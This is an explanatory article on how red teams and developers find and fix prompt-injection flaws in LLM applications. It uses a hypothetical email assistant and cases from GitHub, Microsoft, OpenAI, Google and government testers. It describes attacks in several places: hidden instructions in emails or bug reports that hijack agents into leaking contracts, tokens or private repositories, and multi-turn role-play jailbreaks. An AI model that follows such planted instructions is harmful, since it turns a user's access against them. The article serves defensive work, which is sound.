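# How testers and developers work together to harden LLM applications against prompt injection

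## What is prompt injection, and what can developers change to resist it?

A large language model (LLM) is a program that continues a given text, producing one likely fragment after another until it has written a reply. An LLM application is software that sends text to an LLM and uses the reply. Often the application also lets the model call tools, which are functions the application runs at the model's request, such as reading a file or sending an email. Prompt injection is input that makes the model follow an attacker's instructions instead of the developer's or user's.

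*Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the term "prompt injection" in September 2022, shortly after Riley Goodside showed that a sentence planted in a passage for translation could make OpenAI's GPT-3 model drop the translation and print a phrase the attacker chose. It also pointed out that people were already building products on that model. Three days later, a recruitment startup released a Twitter bot that answered posts about remote work, and strangers soon began dictating its replies.

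In August 2026, OWASP, a non-profit foundation that publishes lists of software security risks, ranked prompt injection first on its list for LLM applications for the third year running. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reported that recorded incidents remain fairly few. The list draws on practitioners' judgement, so the ranking is better evidence of how much they worry about prompt injection than of the losses it has caused.

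### One request, step by step

In a hypothetical example, a furniture company gives its staff an email assistant that can read the user's mailbox, search the company's documents and send messages. Priya, who buys timber for the company, asks it to summarise her unread email and check whether a supplier's new price matches the contract.

The application sends the model a text that ends with Priya's sentence. The text starts with the system prompt, which is the developer's standing instructions. The application places these before the user's text each time it calls the model. Here they tell the model that it is helping an employee and should keep to what she asks. Descriptions of the three tools come between the system prompt and Priya's sentence.

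The model first returns a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool and its inputs. The model cannot open a mailbox itself, so the application's code reads the call, fetches the unread mail, adds it to the conversation and sends the full conversation back to the model. The model then returns another tool call, this time to search for the timber contract, and the application adds the contract too. After that, the model writes a summary, which the application shows to Priya. If she had asked for a reply to the supplier, the model would have returned one more tool call, and the application would have sent a message outside the company.

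Real products work in much the same way. GitHub's *Safeguarding VS Code against prompt injections* describes the loop in a coding assistant for the VS Code editor. The editor gathers relevant project files, adds the definitions of all available tools, and feeds each tool's output back to the model until the model returns a final message.

### Where an attacker's words get in

The US standards institute NIST (2025) uses the term "direct prompt injection" for attacks in which an application's main user supplies instructions that compete with more trusted ones, such as the system prompt. For example, a dishonest employee might try to make a company's assistant reveal its system prompt, or steer its document search towards files that the assistant can reach but the employee should not see.

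Indirect injection arrives in the content that the application reads, so the attacker needs only Priya's email address, not access to the assistant. NIST notes that a third party mounts the attack and that the main user is often the one harmed. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a hypothetical case close to Priya's, in which a user asks for a summary of unread mail and one of the messages tells the agent (a model that works through a task by calling tools) to forward tax documents to a stranger. OpenAI also demonstrated an attack on Atlas, its web browser with a built-in agent. When the user asked for an out-of-office reply, a planted email led the agent to send the chief executive a resignation letter instead.

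Attackers can also use the company's documents, though this route is slower. In a fictional case that Cisco assembled from documented techniques, an attacker edits a page in a supplier's documentation, which a company assistant indexes every week. Eight days later, an employee asks for a summary of supplier news, and the assistant retrieves the page. The application checks what users type but not what it retrieves.

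In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (writing as simonw, 2025) warns against combining three things in one system: access to private data, exposure to text that an outsider can write, and a way to send information out. The email assistant has all three. The mailbox alone provides the first two, and the assistant probably could not do its job without the third.

A jailbreak is a user's attempt to get output that the model or application is meant to refuse, such as instructions for making a weapon. The terms "jailbreak" and "prompt injection" are not used consistently. NIST classes jailbreaks as direct prompting attacks, alongside direct injection, and notes that injected text can itself contain a jailbreak. simonw keeps the two terms separate because developers who think prompt injection means coaxing a chatbot into saying something embarrassing tend to conclude that it is the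 model vendor's problem. In the email assistant example, a jailbreak gives Priya text she should not have, while an injection in a stranger's email lets the stranger use Priya's access.

### Why instructions and data arrive together

Inside the application, the pieces of Priya's request sit in separate labelled fields. GitHub notes that VS Code keeps system messages, user prompts and tool output apart when it sends them, but that the service behind it then combines them into a single text prompt. The model receives one sequence of tokens (words and fragments of words), with special markers showing where each role's text begins. Training makes the model tend to rank the system prompt above the user and to treat tool output as mere information, but does not guarantee that it will.

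In *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026) studied how several models represent those markers internally. They wrapped identical passages in different role markers and trained simple classifiers to identify the role from the model's internal activity. Because only the markers varied, the classifiers could learn only from the markers' effect on that activity. But when the researchers applied them to injected text, the classifiers assigned it to the role whose style it imitated rather than the role on its label. The model therefore represents a web page written in a user's style much like text from an actual user. Across 1,000 attempts to make an agent leak data, the success rate rose from 2% where this confusion was weakest to 70% where it was strongest.

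The same paper distinguishes two reasons a model might resist a planted instruction. The model may recognise the text as tool output and so not act on it, whatever the wording. Or the text may resemble attacks from the model's training, in which case a new wording can get through. Ye and colleagues argue that current defences rely mostly on this resemblance. If they are right, a developer who patches against one reported wording gains little protection.

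### What databases have and models lack

Willison named the problem after SQL injection, an old flaw in websites. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless website builds its query by gluing a visitor's username into the middle of a command, so a visitor who types a fragment of SQL in place of a name gets the database to run it. The cure is the parameterised query. The developer writes the command with a placeholder,

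`select * from users where username = ?`

and hands over the username separately. Whatever the visitor typed, the database treats it as a value to look up and never as a command.

Willison wanted prompts to work the same way, with one parameter for the instructions and others for the data. He soon learned of an OpenAI model that already accepted "instruction" and "input" separately, but attacks placed in the input still worked. By April 2023 he had added a note calling the idea "extremely difficult, if not impossible" given how language models were designed at the time.

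*Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, by David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a database engine handles commands and values by different mechanisms, whereas in a language model "there is only ever 'next token'". Cisco points to a further difficulty, which is that the model has to interpret its input to be useful. A database can look up a name without making sense of it, but the email assistant has to make sense of a message to summarise it.

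David C therefore prefers another comparison, the confused deputy, which is a program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into acting on their behalf. Developers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he calls a language model "inherently confusable" and concludes that some risk will remain after every fix. Where that risk is unacceptable, an LLM may be a poor choice.

Some model designs partly separate instructions from data. A model turns each token into a list of numbers, called its embedding, and a given token normally gets the same numbers whether it appears in the system prompt or in an email from a stranger. *ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov et al., 2025) changes this by rotating the embedding of every data token by a quarter turn and leaving instruction tokens alone. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs, so that (*a*, *b*) becomes (−*b*, *a*). The application decides which tokens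 count as data, so an attacker cannot change how a token is marked by rewording the text.

After ordinary fine-tuning with no attack examples, the share of successful attacks on one standard benchmark fell from 14.7% to 4.9%, averaged over the models tested. On another it fell only from 45% to 36%. The rotation gives the model a reliable signal about where a token came from, but it doesn't force the model to act on that signal the way a parameterised query forces a database to treat input as data.

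### What a developer can change

Adopting a design like ASIDE means altering the model, which the furniture company cannot do because its developers rent another company's model over the internet. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, and others publish their models' weights for anyone to modify, but a team that builds on somebody else's model usually cannot retrain it. GitHub says that VS Code, which works with many differently trained models, cannot control their difficulty in telling instructions from data. OpenAI owns both Atlas and the model it uses, and it responded to one new class of attacks by retraining the model and strengthening the safeguards around it.

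For everyone else, there are four places to make a change.

| Place | What it is | A possible change to the email assistant |
|---|---|---|
| System prompt | The developer's standing instructions to the model | Mark where each email begins and ends, and describe its contents as material to report on |
| Filters | Separate checks on text entering or leaving the model, made by rules, a classifier or another model; vendors often call them guardrails | Scan retrieved mail and documents for planted instructions before the model receives them |
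| Application code | The software that assembles the text, runs tool calls and displays results | Hold every outgoing message until Priya has approved the recipient and the wording |
| Configuration | Permissions, allowed addresses, choice of model | Permit sending only to colleagues and known suppliers, or switch to a model that resists injection better |

Changes to the system prompt and filters make a successful attack less likely. Code and permissions can set limits that hold whatever the model outputs, and David C recommends that designers put most of their effort there. The choice of model is in the last row because it is a setting, but like prompts and filters, it only changes how likely an attack is to succeed.

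### Finding the failure and finding its cause

A tester is anyone who attacks an application to find its faults, and a group of testers is a red team. They document each case in which the application did something it should not, and this record is called a finding. Repairing the fault takes a different kind of knowledge, because a failure often has to be fixed somewhere other than where it appears.

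In one of GitHub's cases, a security researcher placed instructions in a public bug report and asked the VS Code assistant about it. The model followed the planted instructions, read an access token from a local file and sent it to an outside website. The editor should have asked the user before contacting an unfamiliar site, but it checked addresses against a list of trusted ones by matching patterns of characters, without properly working out which site an address led to. An outside address that contained a trusted name therefore got through.

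The repair removed the web-fetching tool from that list and made it ask for approval before opening any new address. The model itself was unchanged and may well follow the next planted instruction too. If a tester had reported only that the model followed a stranger's instruction, the developers could have ended up rewording the system prompt. A developer reviewing the address check might never have guessed that a bug report could steer the model into it.

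The researcher and the VS Code team dealt with the flaws together. Security staff call this purple teaming, in which attackers (red) and defenders (blue) cooperate so that each finding improves the defence. On a larger product, the defenders may be several teams. Cisco counts application developers, machine learning engineers, network architects and the people who secure staff computers as defenders.

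Teams usually track progress with an attack success rate. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful, and warn that its precise meaning varies between studies and even within them. Suppose the furniture company's testers write 20 scenarios, each with a planted email and a goal for the attacker, and try each one ten times. Twelve of the 200 attempts succeed, spread across six scenarios. The success rate is 6% of attempts, but 30% of scenarios if one successful attempt is enough to count a scenario, which is how Damianakis and Psounis (2026) count in *AUTOPI* for a stated number of attempts. Someone also has to decide what counts as success, because judges can disagree about whether an attack succeeded if the assistant drafts the forbidden message but Priya declines to send it.

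## Who does the testing, and how do testers and developers work together?

Some large companies have a central red team that tests one product after another. At many smaller companies, the developers attack their own application. A company can also invite outside experts and show them things the public cannot see, or accept reports from independent researchers, often in return for a payment called a bug bounty. One product may get all four kinds of testing, which differ in how much the testers can see and how a finding reaches someone who can fix the fault.

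| Arrangement | What the testers can usually see | Who makes the fix | How often the two sides talk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central red team | Versions not yet released | The product team | In rounds, which may last a week or two each |
| Developers testing their own application | Everything except the inside of a rented model | Often the same people | Every day |
| Invited outside experts | Whatever the developer agrees to share | The developer | Daily to weekly during intensive work |
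| Independent researchers | The public product | The developer, once staff have checked the report | When there is a report to discuss |

### A central red team

Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) reports more than 80 operations on over 100 products by October 2024. The red team only identifies risks, and each product team has the resources to design its own fixes.

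One operation examined an application that used AI to process video. The application relied on an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common media component, and a specially made video file could make the service contact internal systems that an outsider could not reach directly. The product team updated FFmpeg and moved it into an isolated environment without network access. The isolation should still help if someone finds another such flaw in FFmpeg.

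In another operation, the testers used prompt injections written in a language with little training data to discover the names of the application's internal functions. They then planted an injection that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private user data.

Microsoft calls its repeated rounds of testing and repair "break-fix" cycles. *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* (2024) describes them in the most detail, though for a family of small language models rather than an application. In each round, the training team assembled examples of safe behaviour, partly from the red team's earlier findings, and trained the model on them. The training team then ran standard evaluations and sent the most promising versions to the red team. The red team's findings and the evaluation scores determined what the next round of training would address.

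The red team worked separately from the people who trained the model. It took its categories of harm from a company-wide standard, so its tests did not necessarily cover the same harms as the training data and might find weaknesses the trainers had not considered. The red team's involvement could also be brief. For a later model, *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a two-week exercise, after which the developers addressed several risky behaviours with more training.

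After several rounds, the Phi-3 models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to prompts the red team had used. The red team's findings had also shaped the training data, so this drop is better evidence of progress against familiar attacks than against new ones. When the red team tested a later model in the family, it could still draw out harmful content in all four languages it tried by spreading role-play over several messages.

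In the Phi-3 rounds, Microsoft retrained a model to stop it giving harmful answers, so the 75% figure is no basis for predicting how well an application will resist planted instructions. The furniture company could still follow the same sequence, changing prompts, filters, code or permissions instead of retraining the model. It would need more than one round, because a fix can create a new weakness. For that reason, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest that continual purple teaming, Microsoft's other name for break-fix cycles, may do more to make attacks difficult than a single round of red teaming.

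### Developers who test their own application

Developers who attack their own application can read its code, prompts and logs, and fix the problems they find. In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who did red teaming of generative AI or worked closely with it. Several both attacked and defended systems as part of their job. One engineer's team at a fashion technology company met daily to decide who would attack which part of the app, then worked out where and how to fix the problems it found.

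*SoK* (2026), a review of how well language models find software vulnerabilities, offers some support for testing close to the repair. It concludes that automated discovery seems to help most where the fix is made, but it covers software in general rather than prompt injection. OpenAI has built a similar in-house operation to find, validate and fix vulnerabilities continuously. Its *The defender’s window is closing* calls this operation a Defense Factory.

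A team that can see every component cannot always tell which one is at fault. For *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), van der Maden, Sadek and colleagues interviewed 19 people who build products on language models, mostly models they rent from others. Seventeen had trouble turning test results into improvements. One described a failure caused by six components in combination, which the team could trace only by writing a separate set of tests. Another asked which of the many adjustable settings to change.

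These interviews were about product quality in general, and an injection is often easier to trace than a complaint about a chatbot's tone. If the email assistant sends a contract to a stranger, its logs should contain the planted message and the tool call that followed. The developers still have to decide whether to change the filter that missed the message, the code that sent the contract, or the assistant's permission to email strangers.

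Developers also know what they meant the application to do, which can limit which attacks they think of. A company may bring in outside testers partly for that reason.

### Invited experts with inside access

In July 2025, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the security of ChatGPT Agent, a product in which a model operates a computer and uses websites for the user. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes the test. CAISI's team of specialists in cybersecurity and AI agents had early access to the product, which helped them understand its architecture. They later attacked the released version.

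The team found two software flaws that, under certain conditions, could have let an attacker control the computer systems available to the agent in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where the user had logged in. At first CAISI thought other protections in the product made the flaws useless to attackers. It then got past those protections by combining the flaws with agent hijacking, which is indirect prompt injection aimed at an agent. The complete attack succeeded about half the time. CAISI reported it immediately, and OpenAI fixed it within one business day.

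A tester who knew only conventional software might have dismissed the two flaws as harmless, and one who tried only prompts probably would not have found them. OpenAI's account does not describe the repair, but a day is hardly long enough to retrain a model, so the engineers probably patched the software flaws and left the model about as easy to hijack as before.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) worked with OpenAI from May 2025 through the release of GPT-5 in August. Its testers attacked the safeguards meant to prevent ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 from helping with biological misuse. They looked for universal jailbreaks, methods that defeat the safeguards across many different requests.

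OpenAI gave the testers prototypes of unreleased safeguards, its internal policy guidance, and versions of its models with some protections removed. The testers could read the reasoning of the models that monitored conversations, which helped them work out why an attack had failed. OpenAI also turned off individual protections so the testers could examine one component at a time, and built new test configurations in response to their results.

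The AISI and OpenAI teams, including OpenAI's technical staff, met about once a week, scheduling meetings as needed. AISI would attack a prototype, OpenAI would strengthen it, and AISI would attack again. The work produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports. Some led OpenAI to change the product's engineering, and others led it to correct how it enforced its policies or to train its classifiers further.

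AISI also tested the complete product and found configuration faults that let malicious content enter or leave without triggering moderation. OpenAI changed the configuration to fix these faults. Tests of the classifiers alone might well have missed them.

Anthropic worked with two government bodies, US CAISI and UK AISI, on classifiers designed to detect and block jailbreaks. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports frequent technical discussions and, during critical phases, daily contact. The testers could see the classifiers' scores, so they could tell when a blocked attempt had nearly got through and adjust the next one. They also received models with different levels of protection, which let them develop an attack against an unprotected model before refining it against a protected one. Anthropic patched some of the weaknesses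 the testers found and redesigned its safeguards in response to another.

Much of this work concerned misuse safeguards, so it is better evidence about how to organise testing than about prompt injection. However, some of the attacks on Anthropic's classifiers were prompt injections against the classifiers themselves. Some defences against misuse depend on the attacker being a user. By the end of AISI's intensive testing, developing a universal jailbreak against OpenAI's full moderation system set off many warnings, so OpenAI could expect to notice a malicious user and eventually ban the account. The furniture company has no account to ban when an attacker only emails Priya. The CAISI test is more directly relevant to her assistant because the attack needed a successful injection.

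### Independent researchers and bug bounties

Independent researchers normally start with the public product and can't ask a colleague how it works. The first reply to their report usually comes from staff who sort reports and decide whether the product's developers need to act.

OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety problems in March 2026. The program accepts reports of third-party prompt injections that hijack a user's agent and make it do something harmful or leak sensitive information, if the attack works at least 50% of the time. It excludes ordinary jailbreaks, although OpenAI sometimes invites researchers to private campaigns on particular kinds of harm. Separate safety and security teams sort the reports and can pass them to each other.

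A reproducibility threshold saves staff from chasing reports they cannot confirm, but it can exclude attacks worth fixing. CAISI's chain, which succeeded about 50% of the time, would have been a borderline case by this threshold alone. The furniture company's testers succeeded in only 6% of attempts, but an attacker who can send the same email to every employee may need only one success.

Google draws a similar line between injections and jailbreaks. Its *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* covered injections into tools whose responses directly affect victims, but excluded jailbreaks in a user's own session. *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* (Brown and Jaycox, 2024) says Google received more than 140 reports about its generative AI products in the first year. About one in six led a product team to act, roughly the same proportion as in Google's other bounty schemes.

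Reports were often hard to confirm, sometimes even with a clear description and a video of the failure, because the model might have changed since the researcher tried the attack. Even with the same model and settings, an attack might work only once in a hundred attempts. Staff who failed to reproduce it could not tell whether they had made a mistake, the report was wrong, or they needed to keep trying. An internal tester could have attached the logs and the exact settings. Brown and Jaycox said Google would look for ways to collect such details without compromising users' privacy.

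The schemes have since grown, and so have the payments. In October 2025 Google moved AI reports to a dedicated programme. It had paid more than $430,000 for such reports, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. A year later, Google's separate bounty for open-source software stopped accepting product vulnerabilities because invalid AI-generated submissions had overwhelmed its reviewers, Markovic (2026) reported in *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*. GitHub had already divided its bounty into public and private schemes after a similar influx, according to Hale (2026) in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*.

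Neither of those schemes was specific to prompt injection, but any company that accepts reports from strangers needs people to check them. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, writes that OpenAI's security bounty now multiplies the payout for good reports. OpenAI reasons that a reliable demonstration helps engineers isolate the bug and see when an attacker could exploit it. The scheme also has bonuses for testing newly launched features, which could bring some findings to the developers while the design is still new.

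*SoK* goes further and recommends that researchers who use language models send only confirmed reports, each with a proposed fix, and that bounty schemes pay more for review and patches than for further findings. A fix may be harder to write for an LLM application than for an open-source library, because an outsider rarely sees the system prompt or the code that runs the tools. The researcher can at least identify the action the application should have blocked.

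Independent researchers have one advantage over employees in that they can usually publish their findings. Google asks for reasonable notice so it can fix the problem first, but Brown and Jaycox sum up its position as "we buy bugs, not silence". The prospect of publication gives a company a reason to act on a finding it might otherwise leave in a queue.

### When the finding reaches the engineers

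The interview studies describe a much less orderly handover than the companies do. Eleven of Ren and colleagues' participants said red teaming began after the software had been built, and four mentioned testing just before release. Finding a problem with the design that late can lead to expensive rework and a delayed launch.

One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win. Another attacked weather prediction software and found a way to pause the sensors connected to it. The managers at first liked the red team's fake disaster reports and thought they might be useful for promotion on social media, but later they angrily ordered the attacks to stop. The defenders could not fix the flaw, which was in the system's architecture.

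Both testers worked for firms that sell red teaming to other organisations, so working outside the developer's company did not protect them from this pressure. Being junior or few in number can add to it. On one government project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers, and elsewhere the whole red team was four part-time interns.

Van der Maden and colleagues heard of similar trouble among product teams. One participant said that when testing found problems late, the response was "We're pushing it live and we'll deal with it later." The known faults stayed in the product because nobody would invest in fixing them. Another participant asked whether the team would withdraw the product if it scored badly, and got no answer.

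In both studies, the people who found a fault often lacked the authority to have it fixed. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) argues that an organisation must track and prioritise findings, fix the faults and check the fixes, or the testing becomes "merely a performative exercise". Ren and colleagues recommend involving testers throughout development, when the design is easier to change. A tester could, for example, question the email assistant's permission to email outsiders before the developers build features that depend on it.

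These are small studies, and most of Ren and colleagues' participants tested for harmful content rather than injection. More than half had under a year of red-teaming experience. Researchers also have difficulty checking such accounts against what happens at work. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026), which draws on 22 interviews, notes that companies often do this testing in confidential settings that outsiders can rarely observe. The interviews can show that these problems occur, but not how common they are.

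### Access and independence

Deep access helps testers find more faults in the same time, but some of those faults may be almost impossible for a real attacker to find. In OpenAI's work with AISI, the testers had private tools and information, and OpenAI had switched off the system that would normally ban their accounts. OpenAI acknowledges that they therefore found some failures that a malicious user without such access or expertise would have struggled much more to find.

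Such findings can still be useful, because details of a product's design may leak, and a determined attacker may have months to discover what an invited tester learned in an afternoon. But engineers have limited time, and a fault that depends on disabled protections should not automatically take priority over one that anyone with an email account can exploit. If testers record what access each attack needed, developers can consider that when deciding what to fix first.

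Working closely with developers can also make testers less inventive. A university researcher in Ren and colleagues' study said that testers who know how the developers trained a model tend to look for bugs along the same lines and fall into a "defense trap". Another participant recalled a manager who told testers to avoid any strategy already documented online, on the assumption that engineers would have fixed it, but a red team ought to test that assumption.

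Testers' instructions can restrict them in a similar way, whoever employs them. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) found that changing the kind of risk named in the instructions affected the results about as much as changing the model under test. If the furniture company asks an outside firm to look for offensive replies, a clean report will be little evidence about planted emails. The company needs to keep the instructions with the results so later readers know what the testers looked for.

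Most of the public detail about the government tests comes from OpenAI and Anthropic, whose products were being tested. The AI Security Institute's *How we’re working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* is brief and refers readers to the companies' accounts. It says the institute aims to inform governments about AI's risks and to help developers improve their security. Helping developers requires their cooperation, and a tester who relies on a company for access may hesitate to criticise it in public. Nothing in these accounts shows that this happened, but readers have no independent record to check them against.

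A company can get some of the benefits of both distance and access by testing in two stages. The furniture company could first give an outside tester only Priya's email address, which is all a stranger would have. It could then give the same tester the system prompt, the list of tools and the logs, and ask them to try again. Successful attacks in the first stage would show what a stranger can already do. The second stage would show how much the company's safety depends on keeping its design secret.

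## How does a finding become a fix, and why do some never do?

Suppose the outside tester, who so far has only Priya's address, sends her an email that looks like a delivery notice. The tester has added an instruction below the visible text, in white letters on a white background, to find the timber contract and email it to an outside address. Priya asks the assistant to summarise her unread mail. It gives her the summary, and the tester receives the contract a few seconds later. The tester tries the same attack ten times with Priya's help, and the contract arrives three times.

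### What the developers need to know

The tester could report this in one sentence, but the developers might then spend days trying to reproduce it. In the second stage of the test, the tester has access to the logs and settings and can write a more useful report.

| What the developers need | Entry for the timber contract | The problem if it is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Full trace | Priya's request, the email's raw source, and every tool call with its inputs and result | They know that the contract left but not which message caused it |
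| Versions | The exact model, system prompt and filter rules in use that day | They may test a version that behaves differently |
| Permissions in force | The assistant could search all purchasing documents and write to any address without approval | They cannot tell a missing rule from a broken one |
| Successes over attempts | 3 of 10 | One failed repeat makes the report look false |
| Harm done | Confidential prices reached an outside mailbox | Nobody can say how urgent it is |
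| Expected behaviour | A summary, and no outgoing mail | The assistant appears to have done its job |

The last row matters because the developers built the assistant to send email. Sending this email was a fault only because Priya hadn't asked for it.

Testers should check the permissions by trying them, since a settings page can be misleading. PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls* describes an attack on Rovo, an AI assistant from the software company Atlassian. Planted instructions made Rovo leak company tickets and documents without a click from the user, and bypassed the controls that an organisation can set on Rovo's web searches. An administrator who had set those controls might well have wrongly reported that data could not leak this way.

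Microsoft asks outside researchers for some of the same details. Under its *Copilot Bounty Program*, researchers supply the conversation ID and describe how the attack gets in. In a separate scheme for Microsoft 365 Copilot, which ran in February and March 2026, Microsoft also asked how they expected the system to behave. For a critical flaw in the category that includes prompt injection, the Copilot Bounty Program pays $8,000 for a high-quality report and $2,000 for a low-quality one.

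### Which component could have stopped it?

The developers read the trace from the beginning. At each step they ask what could have stopped the attack there, and whether that defense would still work if the attacker rewrote the message.

1. The email arrives. The company's spam filter could have rejected it, but the message has no attachment or suspicious link, and a rewritten one would look just as ordinary.
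2. The application's code fetches the email and passes its full source to the model, including the white text that Priya cannot see. The code could drop invisible text. The attacker could then put the instruction in plain view, halfway down a long message that Priya will read only in summary.
3. The filter does nothing, because the developers set it to check what users type and not what the assistant retrieves. Extending it to incoming mail would probably catch this wording and miss some others.
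4. The model reads the instruction and returns a call to the document search. A clearer system prompt or a more resistant model might bring three successes in ten down a long way, but nobody could promise that it would reach zero.
5. The search tool returns the contract. Priya is entitled to read it, so a check of her access rights would pass. The code could refuse searches that her request did not call for, but on another day she might ask the assistant to compare a supplier's new price with this very contract.
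6. The model returns a call to send an email, and the code sends the contract to an address that nobody at the company has ever written to. A rule about recipients, or a request for Priya's approval, could have stopped the attack here whatever the email said.

Two small experiments help separate the wording that fooled the model from the permission that made the mistake harmful. In the first, the developers leave the permissions alone and vary the message, making the text visible or translating it. If some versions never work and others work more often than the original, blocking the original would achieve little. In the second, they remove the model and have a test script make the same call to the email tool, with the same attachment and recipient. The application sends the contract in all ten runs.

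So the missing rule about recipients is a separate fault, which a programmer can reproduce every time and fix without knowing anything about language models. The developers can also reduce the model's tendency to follow injected instructions, but they probably can't remove it.

Sometimes the problem lies entirely in what an agent is allowed to access. DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP* reports a 2025 case involving the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to tools. A programmer has an agent that can access public and private code repositories on GitHub. An attacker posts a bug report containing malicious instructions in a public repository. When the programmer asks the agent to deal with open reports, it follows those instructions and publishes information from the private repositories. Invariant Labs, the Zurich company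 that found the attack, said that GitHub's server code had no flaw. Its researchers suggested limiting an agent to one repository per session and giving it access tokens with as few privileges as possible. Invariant Labs also sells a product for controlling agents, although DevClass notes that such tools are not a complete fix either.

### How serious is it?

Microsoft publishes the guide its staff use to rate flaws in AI systems. They rate a prompt injection by what it lets an attacker do. If the attacker can steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf, the flaw is Critical when it needs no user interaction and Important when it needs some, such as a click.

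It is not obvious which of these describes the timber contract. Priya clicked nothing in the malicious email and may never have opened it, but the assistant read it only because she asked for a summary.

Real cases raise the same question. In March 2026 a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot became public under the catalogue number CVE-2026-26133. Instructions hidden in emails or files could manipulate the summaries that Copilot wrote. Positive Technologies' *PT-2026-24950 · Microsoft · M365 Copilot+28* (2026) gives it 7.1 out of 10 on CVSS, the usual scale for software flaws, and lists user interaction as required. The CVSS formula adds a term for impact to a term for how easy the flaw is to exploit, then rounds up to the next tenth. For this flaw the sum is

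4.22 + 2.84 = 7.06, which becomes 7.1.

If the assessor had decided that no user interaction was needed, and changed nothing else, the sum would have been

4.22 + 3.89 = 8.11, which becomes 8.2.

Both scores count as High under CVSS, so the choice would not have changed the label here. Under Microsoft's own guide, the same choice determines whether a finding is rated Important or Critical.

CVSS also has no good place to record that an attack works three times in ten, because an assessor can only choose between low and high attack complexity. *Measuring the Vulnerability Disclosure Policies of AI Vendors* (2025) argues more broadly that AI flaws are harder to classify, report and fix because they often exploit probabilistic systems and lie outside traditional threat models. The furniture company would do better to rate the harm of a successful attack and write the success count beside it,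 since averaging the two could hide how severe a rare attack is.

### Duplicates, owners and quick blocks

A week later an employee reports that instructions in a supplier's PDF made the assistant email out a price list. The wording, entry point and stolen document are different, but the same rule about recipients is missing.

If the team sorts reports by wording, it will open a new ticket for every variation and never finish. If it files everything under "prompt injection", it may overlook the lack of PDF filtering. It could instead open one ticket for each missing control. Both reports would go into the ticket for unrestricted sending, and the PDF report would also start a ticket for filtering attachments. The team keeps both attack texts so it can try them again after the fix.

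Bounty schemes also have to decide who gets paid. Under Microsoft's rules in late 2024, the first person to report a flaw received the bounty, and a later reporter could receive something for information Microsoft did not yet have. Reports may also earn nothing under Microsoft's Copilot rules if they belong to a pattern or category for which the company is already investigating broad mitigations. That makes sense for engineers working on the underlying cause, but it may frustrate researchers, because a new attack that works can be treated as already known.

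Each ticket needs an owner who can change the component that needs fixing. For the timber contract, this is the developer who maintains the email tool. Injection tickets can easily end up with whoever writes the system prompt, because the model visibly misbehaved, but that person cannot restrict who the tool can email. A rule about recipients also affects how the purchasing department works, so someone there has to agree to it.

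Within an hour, the developer can stop the application from emailing any outside address. Priya then has to write to her suppliers herself, which is tolerable for a week or two. The lasting fix lets the application email known suppliers and requires approval before it emails anyone else. This takes longer because someone has to build the approval screen and decide who counts as a known supplier. The team should put an end date on the quick block. Otherwise the staff will probably look for ways round it, or the developer will quietly lift it when people complain.

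A narrower block would be less disruptive but much less effective. cph-sec's *Remediation Strategies*, a chapter in a community handbook, describes a bank's chatbot that revealed dummy user data in a test environment after testers posed as privileged users. The engineers blocked one word used in the attack, and the testers got around this with a synonym. Blocking the tester's address would be the same mistake. The handbook does not name the bank, so the story is better as an illustration than as evidence.

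Blocks can also be too broad. After the GitHub case, someone proposed an optional filter that would show an agent only the contributions of people already trusted to change the code. DevClass calls the idea crude, since it would probably hide many useful reports written by other people. Priya's company would have the same problem if it hid all mail from strangers, because some strangers are new suppliers.

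Some lasting fixes are expensive because they require changes to an existing design. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* draws on a year of attacks by the company's AI red team on agents in use. It advises builders to verify where an agent's tools come from and to have agents prove their identity to one another. It warns that these measures are architectural decisions and cost substantially more to add after deployment.

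### What the large vendors accept as a vulnerability

An outside researcher who found the timber-contract flaw in an assistant made by Microsoft, OpenAI or Google would have to show that it qualifies under that company's rules. OODA Loop's *Google’s AI bounty program pays bug hunters up to $30K* gives two examples of attacks that qualify under the programme Google launched in October 2025. In one, an indirect injection makes Google Home unlock a door. In the other, an injection summarises all of someone's email and sends the summary to the attacker.

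| Vendor | What counts | What does not | The timber-contract attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft (Copilot) | An injection that affects the security of someone other than the attacker | Leaks of the system prompt; offensive or false content; flaws in OpenAI's model | In scope, as Critical or Important |
| OpenAI | Text from a third party that hijacks a victim's agent, at least half the time | Jailbreaks; policy bypasses with no demonstrable safety or abuse impact | Too unreliable at 3 in 10 |
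| Google | An injection that takes harmful actions or steals data | Jailbreaks in the user's own session, under its earlier abuse rules | Very close to one of its own examples |

All three companies want to see a victim, and Microsoft handles harmful content separately, without severity ratings.

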